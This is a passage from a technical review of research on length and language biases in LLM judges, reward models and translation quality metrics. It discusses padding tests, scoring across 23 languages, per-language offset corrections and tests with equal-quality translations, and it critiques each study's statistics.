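A stronger test changes the length of an answer and observes how the judge responds. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five judges in two ways. The padding test used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. Since the content was meant to be the same, an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The score for each judge is

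b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

The score runs from −1, if the judge always picks the shorter answer, to +1, if it always picks the longer one. A score of 0 means the judge picked longer and shorter answers equally often or declared every pair a tie. With 50 pairs, a score of +0.44 means the judge picked the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one.

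The truncation test paired 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, with copies that Soumik cut off at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of their length. The longer answer in each pair was more complete, so a good judge should have preferred it.

| Judge | Padding score, basic prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning with a rubric | Complete answer preferred, basic prompt |
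|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones. All five nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. A judge that just favoured longer text would also pass the truncation test, so the results for Llama and Gemini don't show how well they recognise completeness. Claude's results are more informative, because it preferred the longer answer when the extra text was useful but not when it was padding.

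The test has only 50 pairs, so the scores are imprecise. If a judge declares few ties, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.27. With that margin, the preference for padding is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and borderline for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude and GPT-4o cannot be distinguished from a neutral judge. However, the gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is hard to explain by chance.

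The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the supposed expansion was shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every choice by actual length, so the score is a valid measure of preference for the longer text. But in those 16 pairs, the longer text was the original answer, not a padded one. Repeating the test with only the 34 properly expanded pairs would show whether this affected the ranking of the judges.

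The judges' instructions also affected their scores. GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The last padding column shows results with a scoring rubric added to the reasoning and each comparison run in both orders, with disagreements counted as ties. Under this method, Claude's score became positive, at +0.14. Claude's change is within the margin of error, but GPT-4o's is larger.

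The more elaborate method did improve Claude's agreement with people, which rose from 58% to 69.5% on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers with human preference labels. If people tend to favour longer answers, as they did in Saito and colleagues' data, a judge could become more favourable to padding even as it agrees with people more often, so high agreement does not guarantee that a judge ignores padding.

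Soumik also compared judges' scores for the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type. Four of the judges favoured the markdown version by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale, while GPT-4o favoured it by only 0.10. For Claude and the two Gemini models, this preference was stronger than any preference for length, while for Llama the two were about equal. Longer chatbot answers often have more headings and lists, so some of the apparent preference for length in comparisons of ordinary answers may be a preference for formatting.

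### How far the results carry over

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much less length bias in judges. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges tested had a verbosity bias below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. The paper concludes that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, but warns against generalizing beyond its single set of instructions and its one way of measuring length differences. Its figures also aren't directly comparable with Soumik's. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers that differ in quality, and those differences can decide most comparisons. Soumik removed quality differences as far as possible, so length was the main remaining difference between answers. A judge could therefore prefer padding in close cases and still show little length bias on MT-Bench.

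The effect of length can also depend on the type of task and the method of scoring. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* examined medical conversations as well as single questions. Doubling the length of the answers was associated with a gain in rubric score of 0.68 points for two-turn conversations and 1.23 points for six-turn conversations. These are correlations, so the longer answers may have deserved some of the extra points. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured shorter summaries for faithfulness and coverage. The preference was strong when GPT-4 rated each summary on its own, but not when it compared two.

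Versions of a model can differ as much as models from different companies. Saito and colleagues also describe an early padding test in which Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked judges to compare lists with versions that repeated items. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. Two years later, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge least favourable to padding in Soumik's test. The two tests used different kinds of padding, so comparing them does not measure progress precisely, but Claude v1's behaviour was a poor guide to Claude Sonnet 4's.

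The direction and size of a length bias thus depend on the grader and, for judges, also on the instructions and the task. A developer who has measured the bias of one grader in English cannot assume that another grader has the same bias.

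## The same answers scored in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) offers the closest evidence on whether a translation's extra tokens change its score. It compares the scores eight graders gave to the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The study was about language rather than length, but its figures allow a rough test of whether length could explain the results.

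### The test items

The English items come from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. The items in the other 22 languages come from M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues made by running RewardBench through Google Translate. They removed prompts that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and kept 2,869 items in four categories:

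- Chat (296 items) has general requests.
- Chat-Hard (407) includes items designed to mislead a grader.
- Safety (736) has harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful.
- Reasoning (1,430) has mathematics and programming problems.

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the two responses for a sample of prompts. After the researchers filtered the items and corrected some labels, the speakers agreed with the benchmark in 94% to 98% of cases. The translations therefore mostly preserve which response is better. However, this check can't show whether a bad response is equally bad in both languages, which a comparison of scores assumes.

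Zhou and colleagues scored 100 items per category in each language, or 9,200 per reward model. (The paper's text gives 36,800 per model, but its tables show this is the total for all four.) They used only the rejected responses, because good responses cluster near the top of the scale, leaving little room for differences. A high score in this study therefore means the grader was lenient towards a poor answer.

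The four reward models were URM and Skywork Llama (both built on Llama 3.1 8B), BTRM (built on Qwen2 7B) and Skywork Gemma (built on Gemma 2 27B). The four judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, which its developers trained to judge in several languages. Each judge gave a whole number from 1 to 5, following instructions in the same language as the item, so its score for a Hindi answer could also depend on the Hindi instructions. Reward models receive no such instructions, so their results are easier to interpret.

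### Higher scores in languages with less web text

The table shows averages over all four categories for nine of the 23 languages.

| Language | Mean score from judges (1 to 5) | Mean standardised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
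| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Italian had the lowest judge score of the 23 languages and Hindi the highest, about half a point apart. Each reward model has its own scale, so Zhou and colleagues standardised the rewards before averaging them. The last column therefore shows the order of the languages and the relative size of the gaps between them, but not how large those gaps are on any model's own scale. Skywork Llama's raw median reward on Safety, for example, was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi.

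The researchers compared these averages with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web text. Average reward rose as a language's share of web text fell, with a Spearman correlation of −0.81. The association was weaker for judges.

Two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on, showed the same pattern on Safety and Chat-Hard, the only categories they were tested on. Their correlations with web text ranged from −0.58 to −0.73. The gap between the highest and lowest language averages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3. Both were most lenient in Hindi or Hebrew.

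Not every grader favoured languages with little web text in every category. Skywork Gemma and M-Prometheus both gave English the highest average of all 23 languages on Reasoning, though Skywork Gemma gave it the lowest on Safety. BTRM scored Chinese lower than English in every category except Reasoning, where the two scores were close.

### Acceptance at a single threshold

A developer who filters answers usually sets one threshold for all languages. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by setting the threshold for each grader and category at the median score on a separate set of items. They then calculated the share of responses in each language that passed.

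For reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was largest on Chat-Hard, at 43 percentage points. This appears to be an average over the four reward models, so a single model can have a larger gap. In one comparison, Skywork Llama accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian, a gap of 44 points. The two other judges had gaps of 14 to 33 points.

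Accuracy on pairs was a poor predictor of these gaps. Skywork Llama picked the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. Even among languages with accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points. Adding a constant to every score in a language would change its acceptance rate without changing its accuracy on pairs.

The paper says accuracy varies by at most five percentage points across languages within each grader, but its own table shows URM picking the better Chat response in 97% of English pairs and only 56% of Hebrew pairs. URM can barely distinguish good Hebrew answers from bad ones, so its high scores for bad Hebrew answers may reflect this weakness as well as a constant added to all its Hebrew scores.

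### Uncertainty as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that graders are more lenient when they are less certain. A model trained on a great deal of English may have a strict standard for English answers but a vaguer one for Hebrew answers, so a flawed Hebrew answer loses fewer points.

They measured uncertainty with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each response, which adds up how surprising the model finds each token:

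NLL = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

They computed it with the language model each reward model was built on. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

Researchers often divide this sum by the number of tokens, but Zhou and colleagues deliberately did not. Suppose one tokenizer splits the German word "Wasserkocher" (kettle) into three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, and another keeps it whole, with a probability of 0.0081. The sum is 4.82 in both cases, since the second and third tokens are easy to predict after the first and add little to it. Dividing by the number of tokens would give 1.61 for the split word and 4.82 for the whole one, so the split word would look less surprising even though it is equally hard for the model to predict.

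Languages with a higher average NLL received higher average rewards, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 over all reward models and categories combined. Across the 16 individual pairings of a reward model with a category, the correlation averaged only 0.38. It was positive in 14 of them but fell to −0.66 for Skywork Gemma on Reasoning.

### Token counts in the uncertainty measure

The argument for summing holds only if the extra tokens in a language are easy to predict, like the later pieces of "Wasserkocher". The paper's figures for URM suggest they are not. The first two columns of figures below are means from the paper. The last two are calculated from those means, dividing the summed value by the value per token to get the approximate number of tokens per response.

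| Language | Mean summed NLL | Mean NLL per token | Implied tokens | Tokens relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 2.6 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 2.0 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 1.4 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | 1.4 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | 1.0 |

The summed NLL is 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, and so is the number of tokens. Hebrew tokens are on average about as surprising as English ones, so nearly all of the difference in the sum comes from the token count. The token counts are estimates made by dividing two averages, but the error would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

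The values per token are also implausibly high. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed at random would have an NLL of 11.8 per token. A value above 30 is far worse than random guessing. A trained language model should do much better, so there may be an error in the calculation or an unexplained change of scale. Skywork Llama's totals are almost the same as URM's, and BTRM's are higher. Skywork Gemma's are much lower, at 559 to 954, and may not have this problem.

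For URM at least, "languages with higher uncertainty receive higher rewards" could equally mean that languages with more tokens receive higher rewards. The study did not include length as a separate variable, so its NLL results cannot distinguish between the two.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three measures of uncertainty that do not use token probabilities:

| Measure | Grader | Correlation with score, by language | Correlation with score, by item |
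|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five outputs | URM | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Predicted variance | URM | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement among five judgments | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Disagreement among five judgments | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.24 |

URM predicts five qualities of an answer, and the first measure is the spread among these predictions. URM also uses the predictions to compute the reward, which may explain part of the correlation of 0.92. The results for the judges are better evidence. The researchers had each judge assess an answer five times, grouped assessments with the same meaning, and measured how widely the five were spread over the groups. The judges' repeated assessments varied more in the languages where they gave higher scores.

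This supports the uncertainty explanation without relying on the NLL figures. It doesn't fully rule out length, because splitting a text into more tokens may make a grader less certain.

### Language still matters after the control

The researchers next asked whether uncertainty could account for all the differences between languages. They fitted three regressions for each reward model and category:

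1. score = β₀ + β₁ × NLL
2. score = β₀ + a constant for each language
3. score = β₀ + β₁ × NLL + a constant for each language

The third regression, which adds the language, fit significantly better than the first in 15 of the 16 cases, so uncertainty does not explain everything in those cases. The exception was URM on Safety, although according to the paper's text the fit improved for every model.

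The improvement varied greatly. On Chat-Hard, NLL alone explained 1.4% of the variation in Skywork Llama's scores, and adding the language raised this to 20.5%. On Reasoning, NLL alone explained 21.9% of the variation in BTRM's scores, and adding the language raised this only to 24.6%.

For URM, and probably for the other models, these regressions nearly control for length, since the summed NLL follows the token count so closely. Language still made a difference, which is evidence against length as the full explanation. However, the regressions treat all 2,300 scores in a category as unrelated, although each item appears 23 times. The slope for NLL therefore mostly reflects differences between items, such as a long answer to a hard question and a short answer to an easy one. It may not accurately predict how the score changes when the same answer becomes longer in translation.

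### Slopes within each language

Zhou and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each language relating NLL and score. The table shows how many of the 23 languages had a significantly positive slope and how many had a significantly negative one.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | 3 positive | 23 positive | 23 positive | 2 positive, 1 negative |
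| Skywork Gemma | 1 positive | 3 negative | 23 positive | 2 positive |
| Skywork Llama | 7 negative | 16 negative | 19 positive | 16 positive |
| URM | 16 negative | 23 negative | 8 positive | 23 positive |

The researchers conclude that a general preference for difficult content does not explain the differences between languages, because such a preference would make the slopes positive in every language.

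The same slopes give a rough idea of how each model responds to length. On Chat-Hard, URM gave lower rewards to answers with a higher NLL, which are mostly longer ones, in all 23 languages. Yet it scored the Hebrew versions well above the English ones (0.10 against −1.49 on the standardised scale), when it should have scored them below if tokens had the same effect between languages. A fixed penalty or bonus per token can't produce both results unless the long answers in that category were also worse, which is possible because the slopes compare different answers rather than two versions of the same answer.

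### Comparing tokenizers

Comparing graders with different tokenizers is another way to test whether tokens cause the gaps. The next table combines Serval's token premiums for news text with the average of each reward model's four standardised category means. This requires assuming that Qwen2's tokenizer splits text much as Qwen3's does, and Llama 3.1's much as Llama 3's does.

| Language | Token premium, Llama 3 | URM | Skywork Llama | Token premium, Qwen3 | BTRM |
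|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | −0.30 | −1.24 | 1.00 | −0.46 |
| Chinese | 1.31 | −0.17 | −0.70 | 1.03 | −0.81 |
| French | 1.58 | −0.67 | −0.25 | 1.56 | −0.08 |
| Arabic | 1.73 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.66 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 2.63 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 4.56 | 0.30 |

Arabic and Hindi have the highest token premiums and the highest rewards, which fits a preference for more tokens, but the differences in reward do not match the differences in token count. On Qwen3's tokenizer, Hindi needs 2.7 times as many tokens as Arabic, yet BTRM scores the two almost identically. French and Arabic have similar premiums, but BTRM scores them 0.37 apart. Skywork Llama scores Hindi below Arabic.

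This comparison covers only five languages, and the premiums come from news text, not from the benchmark's answers. A grader's scores could also change a lot with the first extra tokens and hardly at all with later ones. Still, a constant number of points per token seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps.

### A regression that would separate length from language

A better test would compare each answer only with its own translations and include the token count:

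score = item + b(language) + β × tokens + γ × uncertainty + noise

The "item" term is a single constant shared by all 23 versions of an answer, so it removes differences in content between answers. Tokens are counted with the grader's own tokenizer. The uncertainty measure must not include the token count, which rules out summed negative log-likelihood (NLL). Inconsistency in each judge's own scores would be suitable.

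The regression can estimate β because translation lengthens some answers more than others. Suppose two answers each take 100 tokens in English, and their Hindi versions take 180 and 260. If β is 0.01, the second answer should gain 0.8 points more from translation than the first. If β is zero, both scores should change by the same amount, apart from noise.

Researchers would then compare the language constants with and without the token term. If length explained the gaps, adding the term would shrink most of the constants towards zero. If the constants stayed the same or grew, something else about the languages would have to explain the gaps. The effect of tokens might also differ between languages, so researchers would ideally estimate β separately for each one. The benchmark is public and counting tokens takes little compute, so this analysis would need no new answers or human ratings.

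### Scoring only bad answers

The choice of rejected responses suggests another explanation that does not involve length. *MM-Eval* (2024) found that graders tended to score good answers lower and bad answers higher in low-resource languages. Suppose a grader gives a good answer 5 and a bad one 1 in English, but 4 and 2 in Hindi. The grader would seem a point more lenient in Hindi if a study used only the bad answers, and a point stricter if it used only the good ones.

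Some of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they removed the differences in average reward, scores still varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. Repeating the study with the chosen responses would show whether graders are more lenient in these languages or less able to tell answers apart.

This could also help explain why other researchers found the opposite pattern. *Fairness or Fluency* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies in which judges gave lower scores to answers in low-resource languages. In its own experiment, seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 languages. Most judges leaned towards the English answer when the question was also in English. They also slightly preferred answers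 they found less surprising, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. The reward models in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, by contrast, gave higher average rewards in languages they found more surprising.

The two experiments measure different things. A judge that compares an English answer with a Swahili one may reasonably prefer the one in the language of the question. That reason doesn't apply when a reward model scores each version separately, with a prompt in the same language. The same caution applies to *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which translated responses into ten languages but kept the prompt in its original language, and found that some reward models leaned towards English.

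### The effect of translation

The English items are originals and all the others are machine translations, so the study cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of translation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) treats judges' response to translated-sounding text as a separate bias and proposes a training method to reduce it.

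Differences in translation quality might explain why Greek scored so much higher than French. A uniform preference for translations would raise all 22 languages above English, but it would not separate them from each other. A vague translation of a harmful answer, for example, could remove some of the harm and justify a higher score. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models were one to three percentage points more accurate on Google's translations than on a weaker system's, so translation quality does affect graders. Ratings of the translated responses by native speakers would show how much of the gap is justified.

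Such ratings would also show which scores are wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that graders score Hindi higher than English, but did not establish whether the Hindi scores are too high or the English scores too low. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada and Gumma, 2024) reports that language models used as graders were biased towards high scores across eight languages, and recommends calibrating them against native speakers' judgments.

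### Correcting scores with a language offset

Developers can reduce the gaps in acceptance without knowing their cause. Zhou and colleagues calculated a language offset for each reward model and category:

offset = mean score in the language − mean score over all languages

The correction subtracts a language's offset, which is the model's mean reward in that language minus its mean over all languages, from every score in that language. If a model's mean reward is −3 in Hindi and −5 over all languages, the offset is 2, and a Hindi answer with a reward of 1 drops to −1. Raising the Hindi acceptance threshold by two points would have the same effect. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest acceptance rates before and after the correction.

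| Category | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The paper also reports that the correction removed all the variation in average scores between languages, and presents this as confirmation that one constant per language captures those differences. But subtracting each language's average always makes the averages equal, whatever caused the differences, so this result doesn't confirm the claim. The smaller acceptance gaps are informative, though they may somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers appear to have calculated the offsets from the same items they tested them on.

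Some of the remaining 11.6-point gap may be chance. With 100 responses, an acceptance rate of 50% has a standard error of five points, and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 23 such rates. The rest has at least two causes. An offset shifts scores without changing their spread, so languages with different spreads can still have different acceptance rates. Some items also gain or lose more than others in a given language. These differences made up 18.8% of the variation left after the correction, and a length effect would appear among them if translation lengthened some answers more than others.

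Using offsets in practice is harder than in the experiment. Offsets can change with the type of prompt. Skywork Gemma's English scores were below the average for all languages on Safety but above it on Reasoning, so an English offset calculated from Safety prompts would make its Reasoning scores less comparable across languages. The method also depends on identifying the language of each text correctly. Each language needs its own calibration data, which can be scarce where the problem is greatest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers validate judges in every language they use and state where they have not.

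An offset also can't correct a length bias within a language, because it shifts the scores of long and short answers by the same amount. Calibration by length adjusts each score for the answer's length, and could be combined with an offset.

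## Translations of equal quality but different length

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou and colleagues compared languages without deliberately varying length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang and colleagues varied length in ten languages while keeping translation quality as constant as they could. One experiment adds correct text to a translation, and the other compares a shorter and a longer translation of the same source. Every metric gave lower scores as the amount of correct text grew, but only some gave higher scores to the shorter of two equivalent translations.

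### Joining error-free segments

The texts come from WMT24++, a collection of English documents with professional translations that other professionals then revised. The ten target languages are German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese. The researchers took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and joined them into passages of one, two, three, four and five segments. They left out documents whose five segments exceeded 500 tokens, leaving between 37 (Hindi) and 54 (Japanese) documents per language.

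Zhang and colleagues treat the revised translations as free of errors, because the revisers saw the whole document and often rewrote the text completely. If none of the five segments has an error, the joined passage has none either, so its true quality equals that of the first segment and an unbiased metric should give both the same score.

The researchers tested two learned metrics, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, and four judges that list the errors in a translation. The table shows how far the score fell between one segment and five, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each range runs from the language with the smallest fall to the one with the largest. A minor error lowers the score by four points, so the last column divides the fall by four to express it as a number of minor errors.

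| Metric | Fall in score | Equivalent in minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7–5.3 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 1.8–8.6 | 0.5–2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 2.5–9.3 | 0.6–2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 5.4–13.5 | 1.4–3.4 |

All six metrics scored the longer passages lower in all ten languages. MetricX scores fell in 80% of the 472 documents, ranging from 69% in Arabic to 91% in Japanese.

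Small errors that the revisers missed could explain some of this. If one segment in ten had a minor error, the four added segments would contain 0.4 errors on average, and a fair score would fall by 1.6 points. That would account for the smallest falls in the table, but for less than half of MetricX's smallest fall. Justifying MetricX's full range of falls would require real minor errors in between a quarter and half of the added segments, which is a lot for professionally revised text. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the falls are far larger than missed errors would produce.

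False alarms are a more likely explanation for the judges. A judge that wrongly marks a minor error in every second segment would add two errors over four segments, lowering the score by eight points. This could happen even if the judge treated long and short texts alike, because the deductions are added up. Averaging the deductions per segment would remove the effect.

### Pairs that professionals judged equal

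In the joined-passage test, the longer text always has more content, so the test doesn't show whether a metric favours concise or wordy versions of the same content. A developer who uses a metric to pick the best of several translations needs to know this.

The researchers had the language model Qwen3.5-9B rephrase translations of 200 to 500 tokens, five times each. They scored the results with the version of MetricX that compares a translation to a reference, and took the two best for each translation. They kept a pair if its scores differed by 0.1 to 1 point, which left 1,851 pairs. Two professional translators per language then compared each pair without knowing which version counted as the shorter. The researchers kept the 1,759 pairs that both translators judged equal in quality.

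The next table shows how often each metric gave the shorter version a higher score, averaged over the ten languages. A tie counts as half, so an unbiased metric would be at 50%.

| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 49.9% | 48.9% |
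| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With 844 pairs translated from English and 915 into English, the margin of error is a little over three points. MetricX therefore clearly favors shorter text only in translations from English, and CometKiwi only in translations into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the longer version in both directions, as it did with padded answers in Soumik's English test.

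The two small open judges look neutral, but their results are less certain. They often returned error lists that a program could not read, so only 731 pairs remained for Llama and 940 for Qwen3. This happened more often with longer texts, so the remaining texts are somewhat shorter than those used for the other metrics. Within a pair, the shorter and longer versions led to unreadable lists about equally often, so the missing data probably did not bias the result.

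The selection of pairs may also hide part of MetricX's bias. The researchers kept only pairs whose translations received almost equal scores from the reference-based MetricX. Because that version is closely related to the QE version under test, this may have removed some of the pairs to which the QE version would have given the most different scores.

The standard for equal quality was also loose. The paper notes that professional annotators frequently disagree about minor errors, yet both annotators accepted 95% of the pairs. They probably judged that neither translation was clearly better, rather than that both had the same number of errors. So some of Gemini's preference for longer versions could reflect small advantages in completeness.

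### Larger length differences

In 60% of pairs, the two translations differed in length by under 20 tokens, or less than a tenth of the text. A metric with a moderate length bias might score translations this close in length about the same, so the averages could understate the bias.

The paper lists results by language and token gap for the two main learned metrics. Adding up the languages gives the following preferences for the shorter version:

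| Token gap | MetricX, from English | MetricX, into English | CometKiwi, from English | CometKiwi, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 54% | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| 20–40 | 59% | 54% | 47% | 69% |
| 40–60 | 62% | 47% | 58% | 71% |
| Over 60 | 59% | 64% | 44% | 86% |

CometKiwi scores the shorter English text higher more often as the length gap grows, and the increase is steady, as expected from a length bias. The 86% figure is based on only 28 pairs, but the 69% figure is based on 220. MetricX shows a weaker trend for translations from English, and the other two columns show no consistent trend. A metric can therefore respond to length in one translation direction but not the other.

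### Differences between languages

The average over ten languages could conceal a strong bias in some of them. These are the preferences for the shorter version by language, with the number of pairs:

| Language | Pairs from English | MetricX | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pairs into English | MetricX | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 91 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Chinese | 77 | 51.9% | 43.5% | 75 | 44.0% | 39.3% |
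| Spanish | 94 | 60.6% | 37.2% | 101 | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| French | 87 | 60.9% | 43.7% | 94 | 53.7% | 42.0% |
| Japanese | 66 | 56.8% | 43.9% | 70 | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| Korean | 78 | 61.5% | 35.3% | 98 | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Hindi | 95 | 55.8% | 43.7% | 108 | 49.1% | 40.7% |
| Arabic | 91 | 63.7% | 40.7% | 94 | 58.5% | 34.6% |
| Russian | 80 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 89 | 51.7% | 39.9% |
| Portuguese | 85 | 57.6% | 42.4% | 95 | 53.7% | 44.7% |

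For translations from English, the share of pairs in which MetricX prefers the shorter version ranges from 47% for German to 64% for Arabic, but each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The ten figures have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and chance alone would give about 5.4 with so few pairs, so there is almost no evidence that MetricX treats the ten target languages differently. Gemini's figures for translations from English vary even less than chance would suggest. None of its 20 figures is above 50%, so its preference for longer text seems to hold across languages.

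CometKiwi may be an exception for translations into English. Its figures range from 50% for Arabic to 76% for Japanese, a wider spread than chance would usually produce.

Results for single languages also depend on how researchers make the pairs. An earlier version of *Penalizing Length* concluded that QE metrics generally prefer shorter translations. In that version, MetricX preferred the shorter English translation of Hindi texts in 75.9% of 116 pairs, compared with 49.1% of 108 pairs in the current one. Most of the earlier Hindi pairs differed in length by at least 15%, while most of the current ones differ by fewer than 20 tokens. A larger length gap could explain the stronger preference, but so could differences in quality between the earlier translations.

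### The test of natural expansion

Translations normally have more tokens than the source in some languages and fewer in others. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this natural expansion could explain the metrics' length bias. For example, a metric might have learned the length of a typical translation and penalise longer ones. Its bias towards shorter text could then be stronger in languages where translations usually expand.

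For each language and direction, they calculated

expansion = mean of (tokens in the human translation / tokens in the source)

using MetricX's tokenizer. They then correlated the ten expansion ratios with the ten preferences for shorter text, separately for each metric and direction. The 12 rank correlations ranged from −0.37 to +0.49, and none was statistically significant. The researchers also calculated 12 ordinary (Pearson) correlations. One of these was significant, at 0.69 for CometKiwi into English, but among 24 tests about one should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. They conclude that the results do not support natural expansion as the main explanation.

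That conclusion is reasonable, but the test could have missed a real link. With ten languages, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant. The rank correlation of 0.49 for MetricX on translations from English is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

Noise in the preferences makes the problem worse. For MetricX on translations from English, sampling error accounts for nearly all the variation in preference between languages. By a rough calculation, even a perfect correlation between expansion and true preference would be measured as only about 0.36. More pairs per language would reduce this noise, and more languages would help with the first problem.

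The results from the ten languages can rule out large differences between them. If MetricX's true length preference varied between languages with a standard deviation of ten points, the observed figures would usually have a standard deviation of about 11, but theirs is 5.8. So MetricX probably doesn't strongly favour short text in one of these languages and long text in another, at least for small differences in length.

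The test also does not show whether a metric scores one language higher than another, because both versions in a pair are in the same language. The joined passages suit this question better, because the same English documents appear in all ten languages. Researchers could count the tokens in each translation of an added segment and check whether scores fall faster where the count is higher. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the score of the first segment before comparing languages. This removes any constant difference between languages but would leave such a token effect visible.

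### Why MetricX penalises long texts

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's falling scores to its training data, which contain few long translations without errors. Annotators deduct points for errors, so longer translations are less likely to have a perfect score. If each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being error-free, 80% of one-sentence translations will have a perfect score, but only 33% of five-sentence translations will. A model trained on such data can reduce its average prediction error by predicting more deductions for longer texts, even when it detects no errors in them.

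It is sensible to guess that a longer translation is worse when grading ordinary machine translations, because longer ones usually contain more errors. The guess is wrong for long translations that are unusually good.

In another experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers put an error into the first segment of translations into German and Chinese, then added correct segments as before. After a major error, such as a serious mistranslation, MetricX's score changed less as the text grew. A minor error made little difference to the length effect. MetricX's scores may therefore depend on length mainly when the text gives no strong evidence of quality. The fine-tuned Gemini judge showed no such pattern, so its scores may fall with length for a different reason.

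A small model might also rely on length because it cannot learn anything better. The researchers compared MetricX models of different sizes and found that larger ones did not reliably have less length bias, which suggests that the bias comes from the data rather than from limited capacity.

The training data could also create differences between languages. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) lists only seven language pairs with public annotations of individual errors, including English to German and English to Chinese but not English to Korean or Hindi. A metric that has learned from German to associate more tokens with more errors might do the same in Hindi, where the same content can take many more tokens, and so predict too many errors.

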